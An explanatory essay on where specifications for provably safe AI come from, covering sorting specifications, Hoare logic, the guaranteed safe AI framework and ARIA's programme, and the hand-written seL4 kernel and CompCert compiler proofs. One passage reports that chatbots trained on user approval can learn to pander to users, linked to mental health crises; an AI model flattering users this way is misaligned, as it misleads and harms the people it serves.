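# Where the specifications for provably safe AI come from

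## What provably safe AI asks of a specification

Provably safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. Engineers already rely on proofs for some operating systems, compilers and cryptographic code. The proposals would extend that practice to AI systems and, more ambitiously, to their effects on the world.

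A safety proof shows that a system meets a specification, which is a precise and usually mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. "The car is safe" is too vague to serve as one, because no calculation could settle whether it is true. "The car never crosses the centre line" comes closer, once someone has defined the line and which part of the car must stay behind it. If a specification leaves out something that matters, a system can be proven to satisfy it and still do harm.

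Somebody has to write or find the specification, and somebody has to judge whether it is the right one. Most of what people know about either job comes from software verification, a field more than half a century old. One of its standard examples, sorting a list, is simple enough to analyze completely.

### Specifying a sorting function

A sorting function takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. A natural first attempt at a specification is "the output is in order", meaning that if the output is b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, then bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1.

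A program that discards its input and always returns an empty list meets the specification on every input, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A proof of this would be correct and very short. A program that always returns a list containing only the number 7 also passes. The specification is weak, which in this field means that it allows behaviour that the people who wrote it would reject.

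The repair is to add "and contains exactly the input's elements". The empty-list program now fails on everything except an empty input. But the English is still slippery. Suppose someone formalises the new clause as "every number that occurs in one list also occurs in the other". Then 1, 2 counts as a correct sorting of 2, 1, 2, although one of the 2s has vanished. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), which proves sorting algorithms correct in the proof software Rocq, gives that simple test only for lists without repeats, and defines a function that counts how often an element occurs in a list. *Loop invariants* (2012) likewise requires each element to occur the same number of times in both arrays. Mathematicians call two such lists permutations of each other. The Rocq specification of a sorting function f is then, for every list l:

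permutation(f(l), l) and IsSorted(f(l))

Some users may want more from a sorting function than this formula requires. The formula sets no time limit, so a program that tries one arrangement after another until it finds one in order would satisfy it, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements. It also leaves the order of ties open. If a program sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith may swap places, which matters to some users and not to others. Someone who knows what the sorting is for has to decide whether to add these requirements, because no theorem can settle that. A specification is faithful if it allows exactly the behaviour its writers intended, and even the one for sorting needed two corrections to come close.

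### Preconditions and postconditions

Most code works only if certain things are true when it starts. In 1969 C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that puts this into the specification. The form in common use today moves Hoare's braces but keeps the idea:

{P} code {Q}

P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. The whole line means that if P is true before the code runs and the code finishes, Q is true afterwards.

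*Loop invariants* specifies in-place array sorting in this style. The precondition is that the array is numbered from 1 and has at least one element. The postcondition is that the array is in order and is a permutation of "old a", meaning the array as it stood before the code ran. A program that crashes on an empty array still meets this specification, because the precondition excludes empty arrays, a restriction that keeps the presentation simple and is easy to drop. The word "old" matters more, and someone reading quickly could easily miss its absence. Without it, the second half of the postcondition would only require the array to be a permutation of itself, which is true of every array. A program that overwrote every element with zero would then pass, since an array of zeros is in order.

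### What a proof is, and what checks it

Hoare's worked example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, using repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. There is no precondition. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y, which is what "quotient and remainder" ordinarily means.

The proof follows the equation x = r + y × q through the program:

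1. Before the loop starts, r is x and q is 0, so the equation reads x = x + y × 0, which is true.
2. One pass through the loop turns the right-hand side into (r − y) + y × (q + 1). Multiplied out, that is r + y × q again, so if the equation held before the pass it holds after it. A statement that every pass preserves in this way is a loop invariant.
3. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so at that point r is less than y. The equation still holds, and the two facts together are the postcondition.

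Hoare's version takes twelve lines when written out formally. Each line is an instance of an axiom, a small lemma about arithmetic, or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines. Hoare admitted that formal proofs are excessively tedious, but confirming that a line follows from earlier ones by a given rule takes no insight, so a program called a proof checker can do it. Rocq is a proof assistant, software that lets people write definitions and proofs and then checks them.

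The result of checking a proof doesn't depend on who produced it. This is a large part of the appeal for AI safety, since an AI system that nobody trusts can do the hard work of finding a proof, and a short program that people do trust can check it. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), relies on this division of labour.

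If y is 0, Hoare's division program never ends, because subtracting 0 from r changes nothing and y ≤ r stays true. The theorem is still correct, since it concerns only what is true when the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops, and that the postcondition is a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. But a user who heard only that the division routine had a proof, and then divided by zero, would wait forever. Adding y > 0 as a precondition makes the restriction explicit, and a separate proof that the program stops would rule out endless loops. Rocq enforces something like this by requiring every function to be total, that is, to return a result for every input.

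### Refinement and the things a proof takes on trust

One precondition and one postcondition are enough to specify a sorting routine. For an operating system, engineers usually write an abstract description of everything the system may do, and then prove that the code refines it, meaning that the description allows everything the code can do. For example, a description of sorting by surname might let two people named Smith come out in either order, and code that always keeps them in their original order refines that description. Refinements also chain, so if the code refines a design and the design refines the abstract description, any property that holds for every behaviour the description allows also holds for the code. An implementation that always behaves as its specification requires is called functionally correct.

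Every such proof relies on things that nobody has proved. Hoare's conclusions hold only if the implementation of the programming language obeys the axioms used in the proof, so they depend on the compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) and the hardware. Everything that must be correct for a proof to hold of the running system, but has no proof of its own, is called the trusted computing base. It can be a concrete and fairly short list. For the operating-system kernel seL4, it includes boot code, some assembly code and the hardware. The proof checker also belongs on such a list.

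Nothing in the proof supports the specification either. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what people wanted. Proving that a function always returns an ordered list is verification. Someone doing validation might notice that a program that always returns an empty list would also pass, but they would have to think of that program themselves.

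A checker can give a definite answer for verification but not for validation, because validation compares a specification with an intention, and an intention in somebody's head is not a formula. Hoare's claim for the method begins with the condition "If these intentions can be described rigorously". With some care, the intention behind a sorting program can be, and the same is probably true of much ordinary software. It is far less clear that "do not harm anyone" can be described rigorously.

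### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors brought the AI proposals together under the name guaranteed safe AI. Their framework has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the risk, showing that the system meets the safety specification relative to the world model.

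Under their definition, a guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee that must come from these components working together. The definition adds that the criteria for acceptable risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. The sorting example has no such requirement. A programmer can choose a sorting specification alone because anyone who dislikes it can use another sorting function, whereas people who live near an AI-controlled chemical plant can't switch to a different specification.

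The other big difference from the sorting specification is that a safety specification needs a world model. The sorting specification only compares two lists inside the computer, while a safety specification covers the output's effects outside it. Whether a command to brake is safe depends on the road surface, the weight of the car and what the driver behind does next. The proof needs a model of all these, and it holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. Much of this is uncertain, so the verifier's answer may be a probability.

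Ammann gives one form that a safety specification could take, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. One simple way to write that is:

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

Given a world model, the two probabilities can in principle be calculated. Someone has to choose the rest of the line by defining harm, deciding how far into the future to count it, picking a value for ε, and defining "does nothing". For a program that recommends drugs, doing nothing might mean making no recommendation, but for a car at motorway speed it is not a sensible baseline.

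Two of the co-authors, Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, discussed these choices in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*. Goldhaber's example was a rule that a self-driving car must not cross a double yellow line. The rule is nearly always right, but it is wrong when a person is standing in the lane and the car could swerve around them. An engineer can add an exception for people and obstacles, but then the specification has to define an obstacle (does a plastic bag count?) and presumably require that the opposite lane be clear. The world model, which previously needed only the car and the paint, now has to include pedestrians, plastic bags and oncoming traffic. Each exception enlarges both the specification and the world model, and is another place to make the sort of mistake that was in the first sorting specification.

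Ammann's argument in the same interview was more about politics than engineering. An explicit specification and risk threshold give a society something to debate and decide on, whereas at present a single research team may conclude that its system is probably safe enough. The argument has considerable merit, because people can debate a written limit in a way that they cannot debate the billions of numbers inside a neural network. But very few people can read a formula of probabilistic temporal logic, one of the specification languages the programme has in mind. Everyone else would be deliberating over a paraphrase, and somebody would have to check that it agrees with the formula, which is the validation problem again with more people involved. Ammann treats the matter as unsolved in a 2026 thesis, and calls for research into ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and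 methods for combining their preferences when those are only partly known.

### Eight levels of safety specification

Dalrymple and his co-authors place possible safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, without assuming that every one will be a complete formula. A self-driving car can illustrate how the levels differ.

| Level | Kind of safety specification | What it could look like for a self-driving car |
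|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer trains the car on recordings of human drivers and releases it |
| 1 | Human judges | Raters watch recorded trips and mark the ones that look unsafe |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Do not endanger other road users", with a language model ruling on each manoeuvre |
| 3 | Limited properties that people write by hand | A formula under which no part of the car ever crosses the double yellow line |
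| 4 | Logic with learned predicates | A formula that keeps the car two metres from every pedestrian, where a neural network decides what is a pedestrian |
| 5 | Parts that AI synthesises and people audit | An AI system drafts the exceptions to the yellow-line rule as formulas, and engineers review each one |
| 6 | Comprehensive properties that people write by hand | Engineers write formulas for everything that safe driving involves, exceptions included |
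| 7 | Everything that humans might want | Formulas that also cover noise, privacy, the effect on bus services and whatever else people care about |

Level 1 has no text to prove anything about, only the raters' verdicts on the trips they happened to see. Level 2 has a text and is close to what AI companies do now. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. These documents are useful, and people can read and criticise them. But at level 2, "endanger" means whatever the interpreting model takes it to mean in each case, so changing the model can change the meaning even if the text stays the same.

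From level 3 upwards, a verifier has at least some formula to work on. The sorting specification would be at level 3, since it is short, exact, written by hand and limited to a couple of properties. Level 4 specifications can cover much more, but they rely on neural networks to define terms such as "pedestrian", which nobody knows how to define in terms of camera pixels. If the network fails to recognise someone in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, the car can hit that person while satisfying the formula. Even a correct proof would not prevent this, and a proof checker could not find the error, because it lies in the definition of "pedestrian" and not in the logic.

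At Level 5, people review the specification instead of writing it. This seems to save effort, and for a long specification it may be the only practical option. How much effort it saves depends on whether reviewers notice what is missing from a draft, which is harder than noticing what is wrong in it. For example, the phrase "the output is in order" contains no error but leaves out a necessary clause.

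Specifications higher on the scale try to cover roughly more of what people care about, but they are not necessarily safer. A three-line property at level 3 that several experts have read carefully might deserve more confidence than a thousand-page level 6 document that nobody has read in full. The narrow property leaves more harm outside its scope, though, and someone has to deal with that harm by other means. Level 7 would require writing down everything people might want, which nobody has a method for doing, and defining harm alone is an unsolved problem.

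Co-authors Ammann and Goldhaber differ over how broadly they expect the framework to apply. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann said that it was not meant to produce a verifiably safe chatbot that can discuss anything, and was better suited to particular domains such as power grids or code verification. Goldhaber seemed to see this limit as more temporary, and hoped to start where modelling is tractable and expand from there. Goldhaber was unsure whether world models or safety specifications would be the tighter constraint.

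Funding has so far gone to work based on the narrower view. ARIA's programme began in 2024, aiming to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. In November 2025 ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of course, because general AI models had advanced faster than the programme had expected. Ammann reports that £18 million meant for fine-tuning specialised models went instead to general tools for modelling and proof, and that the programme no longer counts on timely international agreement about gatekeepers. It is now applying its work first to cybersecurity. This seems sensible, and it also means that the specifications needed over the next year or two are mostly for software, which people have long experience specifying.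 Specifications that describe effects on people can wait a little longer, though the original promise depended on them.

### Where a specification can come from

The specification matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and these are what people will have to read closely. If a proof that once took a team several years takes an afternoon, most of the work will be deciding what to prove.

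The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also separates the two tasks. One research area covers specifying and validating a system's behaviour, and another covers verifying that the system behaves that way. For verification, the Consensus rates quantitative guarantees as not yet practical for the most advanced AI systems. The outlook it gives for specification is worse, because some of the difficulty would remain regardless of technical progress. Even for one person with fixed preferences, a small mistake in the specification can produce unacceptable results once a system optimises hard for its literal wording. A chatbot trained to say what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions, and the Consensus connects this kind of behaviour with mental health crises and suicides among users. When many people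 are involved, they also disagree about how AI should behave, and voting and other procedures can manage that disagreement but not remove it.

An engineer with a system to verify can get a specification from several sources. People who understand the system can write one by hand, as they have for sorting. Sometimes a written standard already exists, such as the one that defines the C programming language, and people can translate its prose into logic. Where there is no standard, there is often working code with a set of tests, and software can infer rules from what the code does, although those rules will include the code's bugs. A language model can now also draft a specification from a request in plain English, but somebody must then check that the draft matches the request.

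## How the seL4 kernel's specification was written by hand

People understood what sorting meant long before anyone wrote a formula for it, but an operating-system kernel has no such established meaning. The people who specified seL4 therefore had to decide what the kernel should do as well as write that down. It helped that they were also designing the kernel, because they could change either the specification or the design whenever the two disagreed.

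The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the few functions that must run in that mode. File systems, network code and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps them from interfering with one another. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, give its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, who adds that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

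seL4 could have a complete specification partly because it is small and partly because of its design. The kernel offers programs a few kinds of object, such as threads (running programs, or parts of them), address spaces (the memory a thread can reach) and endpoints (where threads exchange messages). To do anything to an object, a program needs a capability, a token that identifies the object and gives its holder certain rights over it. The kernel runs only in response to events, such as a request from a program, known as a system call. It then finishes its work almost without interruption, on a single processor core, so the team could describe each call as a step from one state of the machine to the next.

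The kernel also leaves most decisions to other software. It hands nearly all free memory to the first program that starts, which decides how to allocate it. The specification has to cover what happens when a program requests that some free memory be turned into a new thread, but not whether the request was a good idea. Everything it describes is inside the computer, mostly in data structures the designers defined themselves, so it doesn't have to define things in the outside world, such as pedestrians.

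### From a Haskell prototype to C

Kernel developers tend to start from the hardware, because speed depends on managing it well. People who write proofs prefer to start from a simple abstract model, because complexity makes proofs take more work. As a compromise, the seL4 team wrote a prototype that both groups could read, using Haskell, a programming language whose functions behave much like mathematical ones.

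The developers wrote the prototype first, which required them to work out the algorithms that manage the hardware. They connected it to a simulator that ran ordinary compiled programs on a simulated processor. Whenever a program called the kernel, the Haskell code computed the result. This let them run part of an existing embedded operating system before the kernel had been written in C. They could find out whether a design was awkward to use before doing a year of proof work on it.

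A tool then translated the Haskell into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Rocq. The result, called the executable specification, contains every data structure and algorithm that the team expected in the final code. Nobody has to trust the translator, because the proofs concern the translated text, the abstract description above it and the C below it, and the final theorem doesn't mention the Haskell. An error in translation would only have made the executable specification differ from the Haskell.

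The verification team wrote the abstract specification by hand, directly in Isabelle/HOL. It describes what each system call does, down to the binary format of the arguments and the error codes, but not how the kernel does it. Its data structures are mostly sets, lists, trees and functions. When several results are acceptable, it allows all of them.

Finally, the developers rewrote the kernel by hand in C. Haskell programs need supporting code that is much bigger than seL4, would have been hard to verify, and pauses at inconvenient times to reclaim memory. Writing the C by hand also let the developers make it fast. They could not use some features of C, such as "goto" or taking the address of a local variable, because the team's mathematical definition of C did not cover them. A second tool translates the C into Isabelle/HOL, and this translation does have to be correct, because the theorem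 is about its output.

The seL4 verification team developed the most abstract specification in the project's second phase, when a limited Haskell kernel already existed. They would have had trouble specifying the kernel before they knew which kernel design was worth building. Textbook accounts of specification usually go in the opposite order, from requirements down to code.

### A change of priority at each level

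Suppose a program calls the kernel to raise a thread's priority. The call is meant to influence the scheduler, the code that selects which thread runs next, so the call's meaning depends on what each level of the specification includes about scheduling.

The abstract specification of 2009 has no scheduling policy. The next thread can be any runnable one, or the idle thread, a placeholder that runs when there is nothing else to do:

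next ∈ runnable ∪ {idle}

Priority does not appear in this line, so raising a thread's priority does not change which choices are acceptable. Under a strict reading, a kernel that always chose the idle thread would also satisfy the line, though no program would ever run again. The specification that the empty-list program satisfied as a sorting function had the same kind of weakness.

The executable specification is much more definite. It keeps a queue of threads for each priority, and the scheduler searches them:

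1. It starts with the queue for the highest priority.
2. It looks at the first thread in the queue. If that thread is not runnable, the scheduler removes it and looks at the next.
3. When it finds a runnable thread, it switches to it.
4. If it reaches the end of a queue, it moves down one priority, and if no queue holds a runnable thread, it switches to the idle thread.

At this level, a kernel that always idles violates the specification, and changing a thread's priority matters because it moves the thread to a different queue.

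In C, the function that changes a priority first checks whether the thread is in a queue. If it is, the function removes the thread from the queue for its old priority. It then adds the thread to the queue for the new priority if the thread can run, and otherwise clears the flag that marks it as queued. Finally, it stores the new priority. If the function stored the new priority first and then used it to look up the old queue, it would edit the wrong list. Neither specification layer above has a pointer that could go wrong in quite this way, so the C needed its own proof.

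The theorem connecting the C code to the abstract specification would still hold if the kernel ignored priorities, so anyone who relies on priorities also has to read the executable specification, or at least its scheduler.

### Joining the levels

To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that links each concrete state s to the abstract states σ it can represent. They then had to show that the abstract description can match every step the concrete kernel takes:

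if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

For the scheduler, refinement means that whenever the search through the queues picks a thread, the abstract scheduler could have picked the same one. This is fairly easy to prove because the search checks that the thread is runnable. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The proof models programs outside the kernel as steps that may change anything those programs can reach, so the result holds even if the programs are buggy or malicious.

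Most of the labour went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve, even operations that seem unrelated to them. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150. Some are simple, such as the rule that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Others connect distant parts of the system. For example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

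The finished proofs also showed that, under their assumptions, the kernel never crashes and every system call finishes. On 29 July 2009 the team removed the last "sorry", the word Isabelle users write in place of a missing proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* marks the date every year.

### What it cost and what it caught

| Part | Size in 2009 | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
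| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines of Haskell | About 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, translated from the Haskell | 3 person-months to set up the translator |
| C code | 8,700 lines, or 15,000 once in Isabelle | About 2 person-months |
| Proof from abstract to executable | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof from executable to C | 55,000 lines | Less than 3 person-years |

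Including libraries and generated proofs, the proof was about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Heiser puts today's proofs at well over a million lines. The original proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and about 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that building and proving a similar kernel would take 8 person-years the second time. Another group had spent about 6 person-years on Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family that had no proof.

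The abstract specification took four person-months, compared with 20 person-years for the proof. But much of the thinking had already gone into the Haskell prototype, and the first draft still needed many changes. The first refinement proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification, roughly one for every 16 lines, and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, typically a missing check on program input or an assumption that was too strong. The others made the proof more convenient. The C proof then led to 78 more changes to the two specifications, 44 of them for convenience. The other 34 exposed practical limits that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of an identifier.

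Student projects and a port to x86 processors had turned up 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, and the team made 54 further changes to the code to make the proof easier. The 160 defects amount to about 18 per thousand lines, though the code was new and years of use had not yet exposed the obvious ones. None of the bugs found during the C proof was a flaw in an algorithm, because the earlier proof had already dealt with the algorithms. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. On Arm processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code tested for a null value instead. Though trivial, many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

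The 300 changes are probably the most useful figure here for anyone who has to write a specification. Experts were describing a system that their own colleagues were building, and their draft still needed that many corrections. They found the errors because one team wrote the abstract specification while another wrote the prototype. When either team made a mistake, the two descriptions were likely to disagree, and the proof could not be completed until someone had decided which was right. The proof would not have exposed a misunderstanding that both teams shared.

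Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's point that an implementation proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the abstract specification leaves less room for bugs because it is a third of the size of the C code in the same notation and uses simpler concepts. This is a fair answer for someone who reads Isabelle fluently, but most people who depend on the kernel can't read 4,900 lines of it, and even if they could, they would have little idea what was missing.

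### Integrity and confidentiality

The seL4 team responded by writing a second, much shorter layer of specification and proving that the long one satisfies it. In 2009 they had an access-control model with its own proofs, but they had not yet connected it to the code. By May 2013 they had security theorems that applied to the C code. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where much of the work took place, presented the confidentiality theorem as the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel.

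Both theorems start from a policy, which divides the system into components and lists what each may do to the others. In outline, they are:

- **Integrity.** If a step that component A takes changes something belonging to component B, the policy gives A the authority to change it.
- **Confidentiality.** Take two runs of the system that differ only in B's secrets. If the policy allows no information to flow from B to A, directly or through other components, then A observes the same thing in both runs.

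A security engineer can argue about these sentences without knowing what a capability derivation tree is. Somebody still has to read the longer formal versions and their definitions, such as what exactly A "observes", but that is much less work than checking every system call. If the abstract specification had allowed one component to overwrite another's memory without permission, the integrity proof would have failed. A reader who trusts the theorem therefore doesn't need to look for that kind of mistake in the specification's 4,900 lines.

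Refinement carries integrity from the specification down to the C code with almost no extra work. Confidentiality is harder because it compares two runs, and a property of that kind can hold for a specification but fail for code that refines it. For example, if the specification lets any runnable thread go next, code that picks one thread when a secret bit is 0 and another when it is 1 is a valid refinement, but it leaks the bit to anyone who notices which thread ran. The confidentiality theorem therefore needed a stricter scheduler, in which groups of threads called domains take turns on a fixed timetable. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single timetable into the kernel, and it could not change while the system ran. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a verified version that can load a new timetable while running, for example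 after startup.

Neither theorem would expose every fault in the abstract specification. A kernel that ran only the idle thread would satisfy both, because it would never change or reveal anyone's data. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, developers also test verified code, partly to confirm that the interface is what they intended. These tests in effect check the specification, and they would expose the always-idle kernel in seconds.

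Somebody also has to supply the policy. The integrity theorem does not protect two components from each other if a developer has mistakenly allowed them to write to each other's memory. The confidentiality theorem protects domains from each other, but not threads within the same domain. The project provides a language for describing who may access what and, on some configurations, a verified program that sets up the system to match the description. The people building a system for a particular hospital or aircraft must judge whether the description suits it.

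### What the proofs take on trust

The seL4 Foundation reports that no one has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than fifteen years of use. In the same period, people have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, so the list of assumptions is more useful for a user to read than the proofs.

The list depends on the processor. The following combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the proofs that Proofcraft completed in summer 2026.

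| Processor and configuration | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, basic | Proved | Proved | Binary proof checks its output |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode or floating point | Proved | No proof | Trusted |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, confidentiality since August 2026 | Trusted |
| 64-bit RISC-V, basic | Proved | Proved | Binary proof exists |
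| 64-bit RISC-V with the newer real-time features | Proved in June 2026 | No proof | Trusted |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | No proof | Trusted |

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021), a notice from the research group that created seL4, lists the binary proof for RISC-V as finished, but the seL4 Foundation's entry for RISC-V does not include it. A customer who needs that proof should ask which build it covers. Every row applies to only one processor core. The Foundation's *Development Roadmap* lists proofs for a separate copy of the kernel on each core as due in the third quarter of 2028.

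The remaining assumptions are much the same on every processor, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains them in plain language. Who can check them varies a good deal from one assumption to another.

The seL4 proofs don't cover the kernel's cache management, about 340 lines of Arm assembly, or about 1,200 lines of boot code. Experienced kernel programmers can check these parts by reading and testing them, and for now the project relies on thorough manual review and tests. Proof is possible in principle, since other groups have verified assembly code and the seL4 team once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code. Reviewers can miss faults for a long time. In July 2026 the developers fixed one that had been present in all previous versions for 32-bit Arm, including verified ones. A program with enough authority could crash the kernel by requesting cache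 maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the fault as critical. It didn't make the theorem false, because Klein and colleagues had stated in 2009 that they assumed correct use of the cache functions. The developers then audited more of the code outside the proofs for version 17.0.0, and thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

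The proof depends on memory behaving in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team proved conditions that are meant to guarantee this, but Isabelle could not check that the list of conditions was complete. Only a specialist who understands both the hardware and the proof can review the list for gaps.

The chip must work as its manual describes. Formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, and the binary proof uses them, but nothing guarantees that a given chip follows them. The manufacturer can test whether a chip does, or try to prove it. A customer can do little more than keep the chip within its operating limits and protect it from tampering. Some attacks need no physical access. In Rowhammer, for example, a program reads the same memory so often that neighbouring bits flip.

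Some devices, including many network cards, use direct memory access to write to memory without going through the processor, and could overwrite the kernel. Whoever assembles the system can rule this out by leaving such devices out, verifying the drivers that control them, or using a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. Using the hardware unit is practical, and Heiser describes a system built on seL4 that does so, but the verified configurations do not cover the unit. The 2013 confidentiality theorem required direct memory access to be off entirely and did not allow the kernel to deliver interrupts from devices.

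**Timing channels.** A program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long something takes, for example because another program has pushed its data out of a cache. The assumption about timing channels affects only the confidentiality theorem. That theorem covers the channels in its hardware model, and the Foundation acknowledges that the model omits some. Researchers can't always close the leaks they measure. Sison (2026) recounts that the x86 and Arm processors in an earlier study had no instruction for clearing much of the state inside a core, and that some of the features responsible for the leaks could not be turned off. Sison and others are working on proofs that would cover timing, but these will also need better hardware.

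The assumption that the proof checker, Isabelle, works correctly is the easiest for an outsider to test. seL4's code and proofs have been open source since 2014, so anyone with a suitable computer can recheck the proofs in Isabelle, and a separate small program can check the proofs that Isabelle produces.

On platforms where seL4 has a binary proof, users don't have to trust the compiler, provided they build the kernel with the right settings. Automatic tools compare the machine code with the meaning that the seL4 proofs give to the C code, so they would also catch a case where the compiler translated an ambiguous part of C in a way that didn't match the proofs. On other platforms, including 64-bit Arm, users depend on GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no proof. GCC does make mistakes. For example, GCC 14.2 mistranslated the call that a RISC-V program uses to give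 up its turn on the processor, and version 16.0.0 of seL4 includes a fix. The binary proof deals with one kernel at a time. The developers of CompCert took on the larger job of proving a compiler correct for every program it accepts, which required a specification of the C language itself.

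## How CompCert turned the C standard into a specification

Unlike a kernel's specification, a compiler's can be stated in one sentence that everyone agrees on: the machine code must do the same thing as the source program. To turn that sentence into a theorem, somebody has to define mathematically what every C program does and what every program for the target processor does. C has an international standard in English prose, and processors have their manufacturers' manuals. CompCert's developers had to translate the relevant parts of both into logic before they could prove the theorem.

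CompCert is a C compiler for software in which a fault could kill people. Xavier Leroy's group at INRIA, a French research institute for computing, started it in the mid-2000s. They wrote most of it in Rocq, then called Coq, so the compiler and its proof are in the same language. In March 2026 AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, completed the compiler's qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. According to CompCert's website, this was the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for their use of a compiler.

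### The theorem

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes S ⇓ B when program S can run with behaviour B. The theorem covers every source program S and every compiled program C:

if the compiler turns S into C, and S cannot go wrong, then for every behaviour B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

A program goes wrong when it attempts an operation that has no defined meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. If the source program never goes wrong, the machine code refines it, meaning that the machine code does only what the source program allows.

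Requiring S and C to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict, because a C program can have several acceptable ones. In an example from CompCert's manual, x starts at 0, and a function f adds 1 to x and returns the result. The expression f() − x is 0 if the program calls f first, and 1 if it reads x first. The C language permits both orders, and a compiler may choose either.

A compiler that rejected every program with an error message would satisfy the theorem, since it would never turn any S into a C. Leroy points this out, and leaves it to ordinary testing to show that the compiler accepts the programs people need. That seems reasonable, because users would notice within minutes if a compiler rejected everything, and an error message during development is much better than wrong code running on an aircraft in flight.

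In this theorem, a program's behaviour is what someone outside it could observe, including whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, and a trace of its input and output. The trace also records each use of a variable that the programmer has marked "volatile", usually because a hardware device reads or changes it. CompCert's manual excludes execution time and memory consumption, so machine code that applied the brakes too late could still satisfy the theorem. A smaller omission is that CompCert treats a whole structure marked as volatile as ordinary memory and may optimise away accesses to it, though it prints a warning.

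### A program with no guarantee

The theorem promises nothing about this program:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void)
{
    int people = 0;
    printf("%d\n", 100 / people);
    return 0;
}
```

The source program S divides 100 by 0, which is undefined behaviour in C, meaning that the standard places no requirement on the outcome. The theorem applies only if S does not go wrong, so it does not apply here. The machine code could crash, print 0 or print 7, and the proof would still be correct.

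There are good reasons for the exclusion. An x86 processor interrupts a program that divides by zero, while a 64-bit Arm processor returns 0. If the rules for C required either result, compilers for the other processor would have to add a check to almost every division. The exclusion also helps optimisation. Leroy wanted to let a compiler delete a division whose result is never used, even though the compiled program may then run normally where the source would have gone wrong.

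Users therefore have to show by other means, such as a program proof, that their source program cannot go wrong. If they succeed, anything they have proved about its observable behaviour also holds for the machine code.

CompCert's formal rules have no entry for undefined behaviour. Each rule describes one step that a program can take from a certain kind of state, and a program goes wrong when it reaches a state where no rule applies. Readers therefore can't tell from the rules alone whether a case was left out deliberately or by mistake. Campbell (2012) warns in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C* that if the rules give no meaning to a legitimate C program, the compiler is free to generate bad code for it. A missing rule also tends to make the compiler easier to prove correct, because it removes a case from the proof.

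### Choices that the standard leaves open

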